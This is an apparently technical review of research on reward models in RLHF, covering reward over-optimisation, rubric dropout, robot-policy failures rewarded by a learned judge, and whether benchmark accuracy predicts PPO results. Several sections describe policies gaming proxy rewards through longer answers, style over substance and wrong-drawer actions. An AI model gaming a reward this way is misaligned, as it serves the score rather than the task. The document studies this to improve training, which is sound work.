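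Gains on held-out prompts from the training source can also be less clear on an outside benchmark. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) trained policies on preference data instead of using PPO. It used real user prompts for some policies and synthetic prompts for others, and the same model wrote the responses to both. On held-out user prompts, the policies trained on user prompts had higher reward and a higher win rate. The difference was less clear on MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark. The paper takes this to mean that existing benchmarks can obscure real differences. Alternatively, part of the gain may have been specific to that source of prompts. Testing on a third set of user prompts would help decide between these explanations.

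Policies can do well in a new domain, though. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* used only Reddit posts for its human comparisons and its reinforcement learning with PPO. When the 6.7-billion-parameter policy summarised news articles, people rated its summaries above the human-written reference summaries, once length was controlled for. The model had seen news articles in pretraining, and the task was still summarisation, so this is evidence of transfer to a new kind of text rather than to a new task.

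### When the policy outgrows the reward model's data

C(policy) is the same calculation for responses, comparing the trained policy with the one that supplied the reward model's data. In the three-response example from Gans, C(policy) is 1.4 where the gold reward peaks and 6.1 at the weakest penalty. E is 0.22, so the bound rises from 0.30 to 1.3. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.3 is uninformative. The actual difference between the average rewards shrinks from 0.24 to 0.17 while quality collapses. The bound therefore doesn't predict when a policy will get worse, though it is useful for identifying sources of error.

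More data from the starting policy may not fix the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model usually can't represent human judgement exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in its data. Even with unlimited data from the starting policy, that approximation is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses. In a small simulated task, their reward model was accurate at first but became much less so as PPO changed the policy, and the true reward rose and then fell.

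Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses the current policy is likely to write. On summarisation, this raised the PPO policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds, with a larger reward model as judge. However, the method also measures the KL penalty from a more recent policy, which lets the policy move further. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the KL change 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without correcting the reward model. The reweighting was also very mild. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair a million times more likely under the new policy would count at most 1.4% more.

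A reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses doesn't always deteriorate during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a learned judge's reward with an answer key on all 25,600 responses from a training run. The run sampled eight answers per prompt and compared them with each other, as GRPO does. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and longer answers earned no extra reward. This evidence comes directly from the policy's responses, but it covers only one short run on questions with known answers. A steady average could also hide a small group of wrong answers that the judge overrates.

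### Falling quality on new medical and science questions

The Rubric Dropout experiments by Yang and colleagues track policies on prompts outside the training data. The experiments use GRPO, not PPO, and the reward comes from a cheap language model that scores responses against a rubric (a checklist), instead of from a reward model trained on comparisons.

Yang and colleagues trained the medical policies on RubricHub-Medical, where each prompt has about 30 criteria, and tested them on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts with shorter rubrics written by physicians. They trained the science policies on RubricHub-Science and tested them on questions from ResearchQA. Both tests stay within the field of the training data, although Yang and colleagues call them out-of-distribution. The science test also draws on nearly the same source as its training data, because RubricHub-Science was built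 from ResearchQA. Of the 703 science test prompts, 335 also occurred in the training data, so Yang and colleagues reported results for the other 368. They also confirmed that the test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics.

In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, the weaker judge's score (the proxy reward) and the stronger judge's score (the gold reward) on the test prompts rose together at first. The gold reward peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy reward climbed to 72% and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The gold reward fell further in the science run, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Every late response in that run reached the length limit, so some of the decline may have come from answers that stopped midway.

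Over steps 400 to 600, the reward on the training prompts averaged 98.0% in the medical run without dropout and 97.6% in the run that dropped half the criteria, so it didn't indicate that the second policy would do better on the test. The stronger judge graded only the test prompts, so the experiment can't show whether answers to the training prompts also got worse. It shows that the cheap judge overrated the policy's answers to new questions, but not whether the reward had already failed during training or the policy failed to transfer.

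Rubric Dropout leaves out a random part of a rubric, but all 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Without dropout, a policy can earn credit for being "well-organised" on every prompt by always opening with a tidy list. Dropout removes that credit whenever it leaves out the criterion. The table gives average gold scores on the test prompts over steps 400 to 600.

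| Policy size | Field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The science results are more convincing than the medical ones. Yang and colleagues repeated the run of the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped, and it scored 23.1% instead of 26.2%, just below the run without dropout. This 3.1-point difference between repeats is larger than any medical gain in the table. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest science policy are less likely to be noise, though they also come from single runs.

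Most of the improvement was in substance rather than presentation. For the largest medical policy, dropping half the criteria raised the share of context-awareness criteria met from 31.3% to 44.0%, but the share of communication criteria met rose only from 35.4% to 35.9%. Dropping too many criteria removes the guidance along with the shortcuts. With 60% dropped, the medical score was 27.7%, slightly below the score without dropout.

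Random dropping works less well when a rubric has overlapping criteria. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping them together. This improved the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across both fields and all three sizes, though each comparison was between single runs.

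### Failures that an average hides

An average gold score can rise even as a particular failure becomes more common. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to train a robot policy, a network that turns camera images into arm movements, to open the middle of several drawers. The proxy reward came from Robometer, a learned model that estimates whether the robot followed the instruction from eight frames of the attempt. The simulator recorded which drawer actually opened, so the experiment had a reliable gold reward.

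Robometer seemed accurate on the starting policy's attempts. It scored a random successful attempt above a random failed one 85% of the time. But when the failure consisted of opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Wrong-drawer attempts made up 17% of all failures, and Robometer ranked successes above the remaining failures about 91% of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average:

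0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer attempt above every success, its overall accuracy would still have been about 76%.

PPO then made those attempts more common. Luo and colleagues trained five policies on Robometer and five on the simulator's record of task completion. They tested each policy on 512 starting positions.

| Outcome | Average Robometer score before training | Share before training | Share after training on Robometer | Share after training on completion |
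|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 0.64 | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 0.61 | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.7% | 47.6% | 53.2% |

Training on Robometer added slightly more wrong-drawer failures than successes. The normalised drop ratio of 10.2/13.9, or 0.73, looks respectable but does not reflect these failures because it is calculated from success alone.

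The average scores explain why. As in the three-response example, the best policy under a KL penalty weights each attempt by exp(score/λ). When λ is large, this is close to 1 + score/λ, so

new share ≈ old share × (1 + (outcome's average score − overall average score)/λ).

Robometer's overall average score was 0.32. Successes scored 0.32 above that average and wrong-drawer attempts 0.29 above, so both should become more common at the expense of the other failures. Scoring successes slightly higher on average isn't enough to prevent wrong-drawer attempts from increasing, because a type of failure can become more common whenever it scores above the attempts it replaces.

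Luo and colleagues worked out this explanation for the drawer task after training, but they tested it on another task by making a prediction before training. In that task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks mainly replaced correct ones. They predicted that training with Robometer would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements, where wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

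A developer can make the same check before PPO by sampling from the starting policy, labelling the types of failure and comparing their average scores. This takes far fewer labels than following a whole run. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. The check can only find failures that the starting policy already produces and that someone thinks to label, so it doesn't replace checks on the policy's responses during training.

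Luo and colleagues trained the drawer policies and ran their main test on the same task in the same simulator, so those results concern on-policy accuracy. They also tested transfer by running the policies on a physical robot without further training. The starting policy succeeded in 10.8% of trials and had wrong-drawer failures in 8.3%. Training on Robometer raised these rates to 17.5% and 24.2%, and training on completion raised them to 20.0% and 10.0%. Both the gain in success and the increase in wrong-drawer failures carried over to the real robot.

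## Do reward models with higher benchmark accuracy train better policies?

PPO experiments support using benchmark accuracy to reject bad reward models, but not to choose among decent ones. When reward models vary widely in quality, the more accurate ones train better policies. Among the models a developer would seriously consider, accuracy has had little relation to the PPO result, and some of the most accurate have trained some of the weakest policies.

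### Small gains from better reward models

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues improved a reward model in two ways and checked whether the policy improved too. They increased its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters, and its training data from about 61,000 comparisons to about 260,000. The smaller dataset was UltraFeedback, with preferences from GPT-4, and the larger one added five other sources. They used each of the four resulting reward models to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts. RewardBench, in the third column, is a popular collection of response pairs for measuring reward model accuracy.

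| Reward model size | Training comparisons | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model (starting policy) | – | – | about 51 | 46.0 | 56.8 |
| 13 billion | 61,000 | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion | 260,000 | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion | 61,000 | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion | 260,000 | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

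The best-of-16 average covers only tasks with long answers, so it isn't on the same scale as the PPO average.

PPO raised the policy's average score by about five or six points with each of the four reward models. But the policy trained with the most accurate reward model had the lowest average, and the policy trained with the least accurate had the second highest. The best policy led that second one by only 0.6 points, mostly because of school maths. An appendix reports an average of 61.7 for the same set-up that scored 62.2 in the main results, so a 0.6-point lead could easily be noise. In another experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, replacing an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average from 64.9 to 65.8.

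One reason for the weak relation is that RewardBench counts skills that PPO had little room to improve. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the larger dataset beat the 70-billion-parameter one trained on UltraFeedback by 6.2 points on RewardBench. About four fifths of that lead came from safety pairs, where the smaller model scored 85.9% and the larger one 63.7%. The starting policy already scored 91.8 on the safety tests, so a reward model that judged safety better could add little.

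The maths results suggest that the value of a good reward model also depends on the PPO prompts, which a benchmark score doesn't take into account. When the 70-billion reward model trained on the larger dataset chose the best of 16 responses, the share of correct GSM8K answers rose from 46.0% to 67.5%, but PPO with the same reward model raised it only to 51.5%. The reward model could evidently pick out many correct answers, but the general prompts used in PPO gave the policy little training in producing them. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on questions from the GSM8K training set instead, both 70-billion reward models brought large gains, and the best policy reached 62%. The 13-billion reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with maths prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts.

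### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Four reward models are too few to estimate a correlation. The ten from Wen and colleagues allow a better estimate. They trained these models on partly flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold reward. All ten started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which was also the starting policy, and were trained on about 105,000 comparisons. Accuracy is how often a proxy orders RewardBench responses the same way as the gold model. The outcome measure is the normalised drop ratio, which is the gain from training on the proxy relative to training on the gold reward.

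| Relation between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. Kendall correlation is easier to interpret because it is based on how many pairs of reward models the two rankings put in the same order. A value of 0.47 means that 73% of pairs are in the same order, and 0.66 means 83%. The more accurate of two of these reward models would therefore train the better policy with PPO about three times out of four.

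Mean reciprocal rank measures how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate of the nine proxies. It is 1 if that proxy always trains the best policy and 0.5 if it always trains the second best. The PPO figure is 0.52, compared with 0.31 for choosing at random, so picking by accuracy is useful but far from reliable.

Accuracy is symmetric in this design, because if model A agrees with model B on 80% of pairs, B also agrees with A on 80%. But a policy trained on A can score well under B while a policy trained on B scores badly under A. Wen and colleagues found no clear symmetry in these outcomes, and PPO gave more extreme values than best-of-n. No measure of agreement can predict differences between the two directions, however good the test pairs are.

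Wen and colleagues expected best-of-n to be more predictable than PPO because it stays closer to the starting policy. To test whether keeping PPO closer would help, they repeated the experiment with several KL penalties. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.10. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38. The main experiment, also with no penalty, gave a Spearman correlation of 0.61, so the apparent improvement may be partly noise.

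### Changing the test pairs

The correlation also depends on which pairs the accuracy test contains. Wen and colleagues made several versions of the test, each replacing the RewardBench responses with new ones from a single language model. Under PPO, responses from the starting policy gave a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for three other models and 0.61 for the original mixture. This is at most a small advantage, because the standard deviation between samples was about 0.04. Under best-of-n, the starting policy's responses gave the lowest correlation. They were also not fully on-policy for PPO, because they came from the policy before training.

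The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward, then built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when the pairs compared middling responses with poor ones, but for PPO, pairs of very good and middling responses worked better. This makes sense because PPO optimises harder, so most of the responses it compares later in training are good. A reward model can therefore pass an ordinary test and still guide PPO poorly if it separates bad responses from middling ones but confuses good with excellent.

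A reward model's accuracy on one kind of prompt was not always the best predictor of downstream results on that kind. Under best-of-n, accuracy on code pairs best predicted results on code prompts, with a correlation of 0.72, and accuracy on maths pairs best predicted results on maths prompts, with 0.61. Under PPO, however, results on maths prompts correlated less with accuracy on maths pairs (0.15) than with accuracy on safety pairs (0.31). Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO trains one policy on all the prompts, so errors on one kind can change its behaviour on another, whereas best-of-n makes a separate choice for each prompt. They did not test this explanation directly.

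They also had GPT-4o rewrite some of the test prompts, either rewording them or writing new ones in the same category. Under PPO, the correlation fell steadily as the share of rewritten prompts grew. Even rewording that kept the meaning weakened it, so if a benchmark's prompts differ from those the policy will face, the correlation is probably lower than the main reported figure of 0.61.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and the PPO outcome slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, and the best of the other ranking measures reached 0.69. With the total number of responses fixed, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test grew. But people need more comparisons to rank five responses than to judge one pair. When Wen and colleagues simulated imperfect annotators and fixed the number of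 comparisons, extra responses per prompt brought no significant advantage under PPO.

### Why flipped labels are an easy case

Randomly flipped labels weaken a reward model's preferences without changing their direction. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the recorded preference for A becomes

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's lead falls from 2.2 points to 1.0. With unlimited data, a reward model would still rank A and B correctly as long as fewer than half the labels were flipped, so the errors in this experiment come largely from limited, noisy data. Real labels can contain consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers, and more data would only teach a reward model those biases more precisely.

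Wen and colleagues tested two other sources of error, though only with best-of-n. One test varied the size of the reward models, using Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The other varied the amount of training data, from a tenth of the dataset to all of it. Accuracy was a significantly worse predictor when the amount of data varied than when model size did. Reward models from different developers usually differ in both, so a developer choosing between them could find accuracy less predictive than the correlation of 0.61 suggests.

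Even purely random errors give diminishing returns to accuracy. Assume, as in the earlier calculation for random error, that gold rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed. A fixed share of any gain in proxy reward is then real. Wen and colleagues relate this share to accuracy through an integral that they solve numerically, but it also has a simple exact form (with the angle in radians):

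real share = cos²(π × (1 − accuracy)).

| Accuracy | Real share of the proxy gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% adds 0.31 to the real share, but raising it from 90% to 100% adds only 0.10. So even in this ideal case, if most reward models scored above 90% on a benchmark, their real shares would differ little.

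Not all of the results followed this curve. With one gold model, the gold reward under best-of-n hardly declined, whichever proxy was used for selection. With another, trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold reward declined for nearly every proxy, although some of the proxies were about as accurate as in the first case. Independent normal errors can't make the gold reward decline, so some of the proxies' errors must have been systematic, even though the labels were flipped at random.

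### Seventeen PPO runs on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 with results on actual tasks instead of another reward model's scores. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic and questions with several equally good answers. In the best-of-n test, 113 reward models each chose from the same 16 responses to each task prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result across seven evaluations, including maths, code and factual questions, was 0.87.

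That correlation depends partly on the policy that wrote the responses, an 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3 SFT. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies but found them unsuitable because more of their 16 responses were correct. When most responses are correct, a good reward model can improve only a little on a poor one, so the correlation would probably be lower for a stronger policy.

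They then trained the same policy with PPO using 17 reward models. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. A version trained by DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompt source as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately bad (flipped labels) | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
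| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Different prompt source | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

In the first row, the benefit of accuracy levels off quickly. The nine reward models differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but all nine policies finished within 1.2 points of each other, close to the DPO result. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.26, and the standard deviation of the PPO results is 0.4 points. Variation between training runs could explain both. Under best-of-16, the correlation for the same nine reward models is about 0.7.

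The deliberately bad reward models show that accuracy does matter at the low end. The worst, with 6.1% accuracy, led to a policy that scored 38.0, far below its starting score. One with 22% accuracy, just below the 25% expected from guessing, left the policy's score unchanged. The one with 41% accuracy raised the score to 56.4, a gain less than half as large as the better reward models produced.

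Across all 17 runs, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the PPO result is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the single worst reward model. The higher figure mostly reflects one model that nobody would have used, so it doesn't show that RewardBench 2 can rank serious candidates.

### Lineage and prompt source

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores trained some of the weakest policies. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy started from Tulu 3 SFT. These two models share a base model but were trained differently afterwards. The same three reward models were the best of the 17 under best-of-16 sampling, which used them to select among the initial policy's responses, so the problem appeared only once PPO used their scores to change the policy.

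Malik and colleagues don't establish why. They found that reward models slightly but significantly favour responses from their own model family. A Llama-based reward model might therefore have pulled the policy towards Llama's habits instead of better answers, though they didn't test this. They repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05), and the gap remained. But if these reward models' scores were widely spread, or if PPO was over-optimising them, a stronger penalty would have been a more useful check.

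The two reward models with a different prompt source were trained only on Skywork, a set of 80,000 comparisons drawn from existing datasets, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection. Policies trained with them scored about 1.5 to 3 points below the average of the first group. Reward models trained on both datasets produced policies as good as those from reward models trained on Tulu data alone, so adding Skywork data to Tulu data did no visible harm.

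Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should train a model from their policy's own lineage with the recipe behind the highest-scoring reward model, rather than download that reward model.

### Effects the best checkpoint can hide

Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which hides any later decline and could exaggerate the plateau. Gao and colleagues found that small and large reward models gave similar gains early in PPO and differed mainly in how long the gains lasted. If the same is true here, selecting the best checkpoint would remove most of the difference between the reward models scoring 49.8 and 68.5. The results show that reward models with quite different accuracy can train policies to a similar peak, but not that they are equally resistant to over-optimisation. Developers who have no task scores for choosing a checkpoint might see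 larger differences.

The plateau might also be due to the policy's size, the prompts or the amount of training, any of which could have limited every run to about 60 points whichever reward model was used. A control run with rewards based on checked answers would help test this on tasks such as maths and code, but Malik and colleagues did not include one.

### Larger reward models under GRPO

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models using GRPO with no KL penalty, rather than PPO. To compare reward models, the team trained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same 82,000 comparisons. RewardBench accuracy rose with size, from 92.0% to 93.2%, 93.6% and 95.2%. The team then used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

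The main outcome was the score on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts on which a GPT-4 model compares the policy's answers with those of a baseline. The policy trained with the largest reward model scored best, especially under style control, which tries to separate the substance of an answer from its style. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored much lower with style control than without it, so the uncorrected score considerably overstated how good that reward model was. This policy's responses had grown longer as its reward rose, while those of the policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter model stayed much more stable in length.

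The differences extended beyond chat. The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model was about 3% more accurate on AIME 2025, a maths competition, than the one trained with the 7-billion-parameter model, while their code results differed by less than 1%. Training prompts in this stage excluded maths and competitive programming.

Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model was also unstable. To try to stabilise it, Wang and colleagues started from a version with a small KL penalty and made two changes. They averaged the training loss within each response before averaging across responses, which discourages long answers, and they limited every reward to between −1 and 1.

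| Settings with the 7-billion reward model | Step of best checkpoint | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| With averaging by response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| With limited rewards as well | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

Limiting the rewards let the uncorrected ArenaHard score improve for 400 more steps, but the style-controlled score and the maths score both fell, so at least part of the apparent improvement was probably in style. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy, training was stable without these measures, and leaving them out gave slightly better scores.

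Wang and colleagues conclude that a low RewardBench score usually predicts poor results, but the highest score doesn't guarantee the best policy. They suspect that gains above 90% matter less than whether a reward model is easy to hack. Their experiment can't separate the two, because the larger reward models were also more accurate. A fairer test of accuracy would compare reward models of the same size with different scores, as Malik and colleagues mostly did.

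### Do the studies disagree?

| Study | Optimiser and KL penalty | Reward models | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | PPO, 0.05 or 0.0325 | 4 | Size and data | No clear relation with accuracy |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO, none in the main test | 10 | Share of flipped labels | Rank correlation of 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO, mostly 0.05 | 17 | Data, lineage and settings | Plateau among decent reward models |
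| Wang and colleagues | GRPO, none | 4 | Size | Largest and most accurate did best |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the range of reward model quality each study covered. Suppose that each extra point of accuracy adds 0.1 points to the policy's score, and that results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the reward models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation between accuracy and policy score will be about 0.97. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the correlation will be about 0.51, even though each point of accuracy still adds 0.1 points to the score. A study that includes very bad reward models will therefore usually find a stronger relation than one that compares only good ones.

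The range of accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues covered the narrowest range and still found clear differences. The amount of optimisation probably matters too. Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so the policy could exploit weaknesses in the smaller reward models. Ivison and colleagues used a penalty and a single pass over the prompts, and the difference between their 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter reward models grew when they weakened the penalty.

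The evidence on lineage is more mixed. Wang and colleagues trained their final policies, based on Qwen3, with a reward model based on the earlier Qwen2.5. In one run, an 8-billion-parameter policy's ArenaHard score rose from 70 to 91, and its code results also improved. A reward model and policy from different generations can evidently work well together, at least under GRPO. The two studies agree on prompt source. Wang and colleagues found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's data often destabilised training or made it collapse.

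Some results probably conflict because the benchmarks test different things. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO to train policies with 17 reward models and measured the policies' cultural awareness. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on a benchmark designed for cultural awareness explained more than 60%. But even a relevant benchmark can predict policy performance poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models judge responses for individual users, and accuracy on it had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with PPO results. For two older benchmarks, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.14. Judging from these values, the comparison probably included only about six reward models, so the correlations are very uncertain.

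Benchmark accuracy also doesn't always predict whether a policy will collapse. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that write out their judgements and score similarly on three benchmarks. When each trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy became much worse at general tasks, science, code and following instructions. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. One possible cause is reward variance, which Razin and colleagues treat as separate from accuracy.

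The level at which accuracy stops helping also differs between studies, so developers can't adopt a fixed cut-off. One of Malik and colleagues' deliberately bad reward models scored 67.9% on the original RewardBench, and the policy trained with it scored almost four points below the plateau. Ivison and colleagues' weakest reward model scored 61.0% on the same benchmark, yet the policy trained with it came within 0.6 points of their best.

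## Why can a more accurate reward model train a worse policy?

Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but PPO and similar algorithms also use the distances between them. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give the policy's usual responses almost the same score, which makes the policy learn very slowly. Razin and colleagues proved this and tested it with RLOO and GRPO, not PPO.

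### The same ranking with a different spread

Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the responses that a given policy is likely to write. For one prompt, it is

reward variance = average over the policy's responses of (score − average score)².

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and two reward models both rank them correctly.

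| Response | Probability under a strong policy | Probability under a weak policy | Score from model X | Score from model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Fair | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 0.1% | 50.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the strong policy, the reward variance is 0.090 with X and 0.001 with Y. Almost all of Y's range is the gap between the other responses and one that this policy rarely produces. If each response has its own adjustable parameter, the log-odds of a good response over a fair one initially grow 30 times as fast with X as with Y. A KL penalty makes the difference permanent. At λ = 0.05, the best policy for X almost always gives the good response, while the best policy for Y gives it 60% of the time.

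For the weak policy, the reward variance is 0.16 with X and 0.25 with Y, so Y now trains it slightly faster. Reward variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy, and a benchmark that tests reward models on their own cannot measure it.

### A lower limit on learning time

In policy-gradient training, each response pushes the policy in proportion to how far its score lies from the policy's average. If all the likely responses score close to the average, every push is small. The pushes could still grow quickly once training began, but Razin and colleagues show that they don't, because low variance also keeps the gradient's own rate of change small. Their theorem is

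training time ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the training time is how long it takes to raise the average reward on a prompt by a chosen amount. The variance is an average over the training prompts, under the starting policy. The limit applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy reward. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. For a simpler policy with a separate parameter for every response, the power is −1/2, and the same cut raises the minimum about 32-fold.

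The theorem's bound is far too loose to predict the number of steps in a real run, because C shrinks with the square of the maximum response length. The theorem guarantees slow learning when variance is low, but it doesn't rule out slow learning when variance is high. The proof also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and leaves out PPO's clipping.

A second theorem, for the simpler kind of policy, compares two extreme reward models. The first ranks every response correctly, but the policy trained on it improves arbitrarily slowly. The second scores one good response far above the others and ranks the rest in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, yet the policy improves quickly if it already writes the good response reasonably often. Best-of-n, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal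 for it. This may partly explain why accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

### Six reward models and one policy

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on example answers. ArmoRM, a public reward model, supplied the gold reward and the preference labels. They trained five reward models on the same 33,000 prompts, but varied the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the starting policy. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold reward by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts, which doesn't change how responses to the same prompt are ranked.

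| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
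| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

On-policy accuracy is measured on the starting policy's responses, and off-policy accuracy on UltraFeedback's. Before measuring variance, the researchers rescaled each reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. Each variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of that model's total variance that comes from score differences between responses to the same prompt. For the gold reward, that share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from some prompts scoring higher than others, which doesn't help a policy choose between answers.

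The shrunken gold reward raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. This shows that perfect accuracy isn't enough, but the researchers deliberately caused the problem by almost removing the reward signal on half the prompts. A more telling result is that training on a proxy also worked better than training on the unaltered gold reward for the first couple of epochs.

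The next table gives the correlations with the gain in reward after one epoch, which in their software was half a pass over the prompts.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with proxy gain | Correlation with gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.68 | 0.94 |

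These correlations cover only six reward models. The approximate 95% interval is 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.83, and −0.93 to 0.52 for the correlation of −0.51. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy also rise together almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.99. Only the artificial sixth model separates the two, so we can't tell from the other five which one made a reward model a good teacher.

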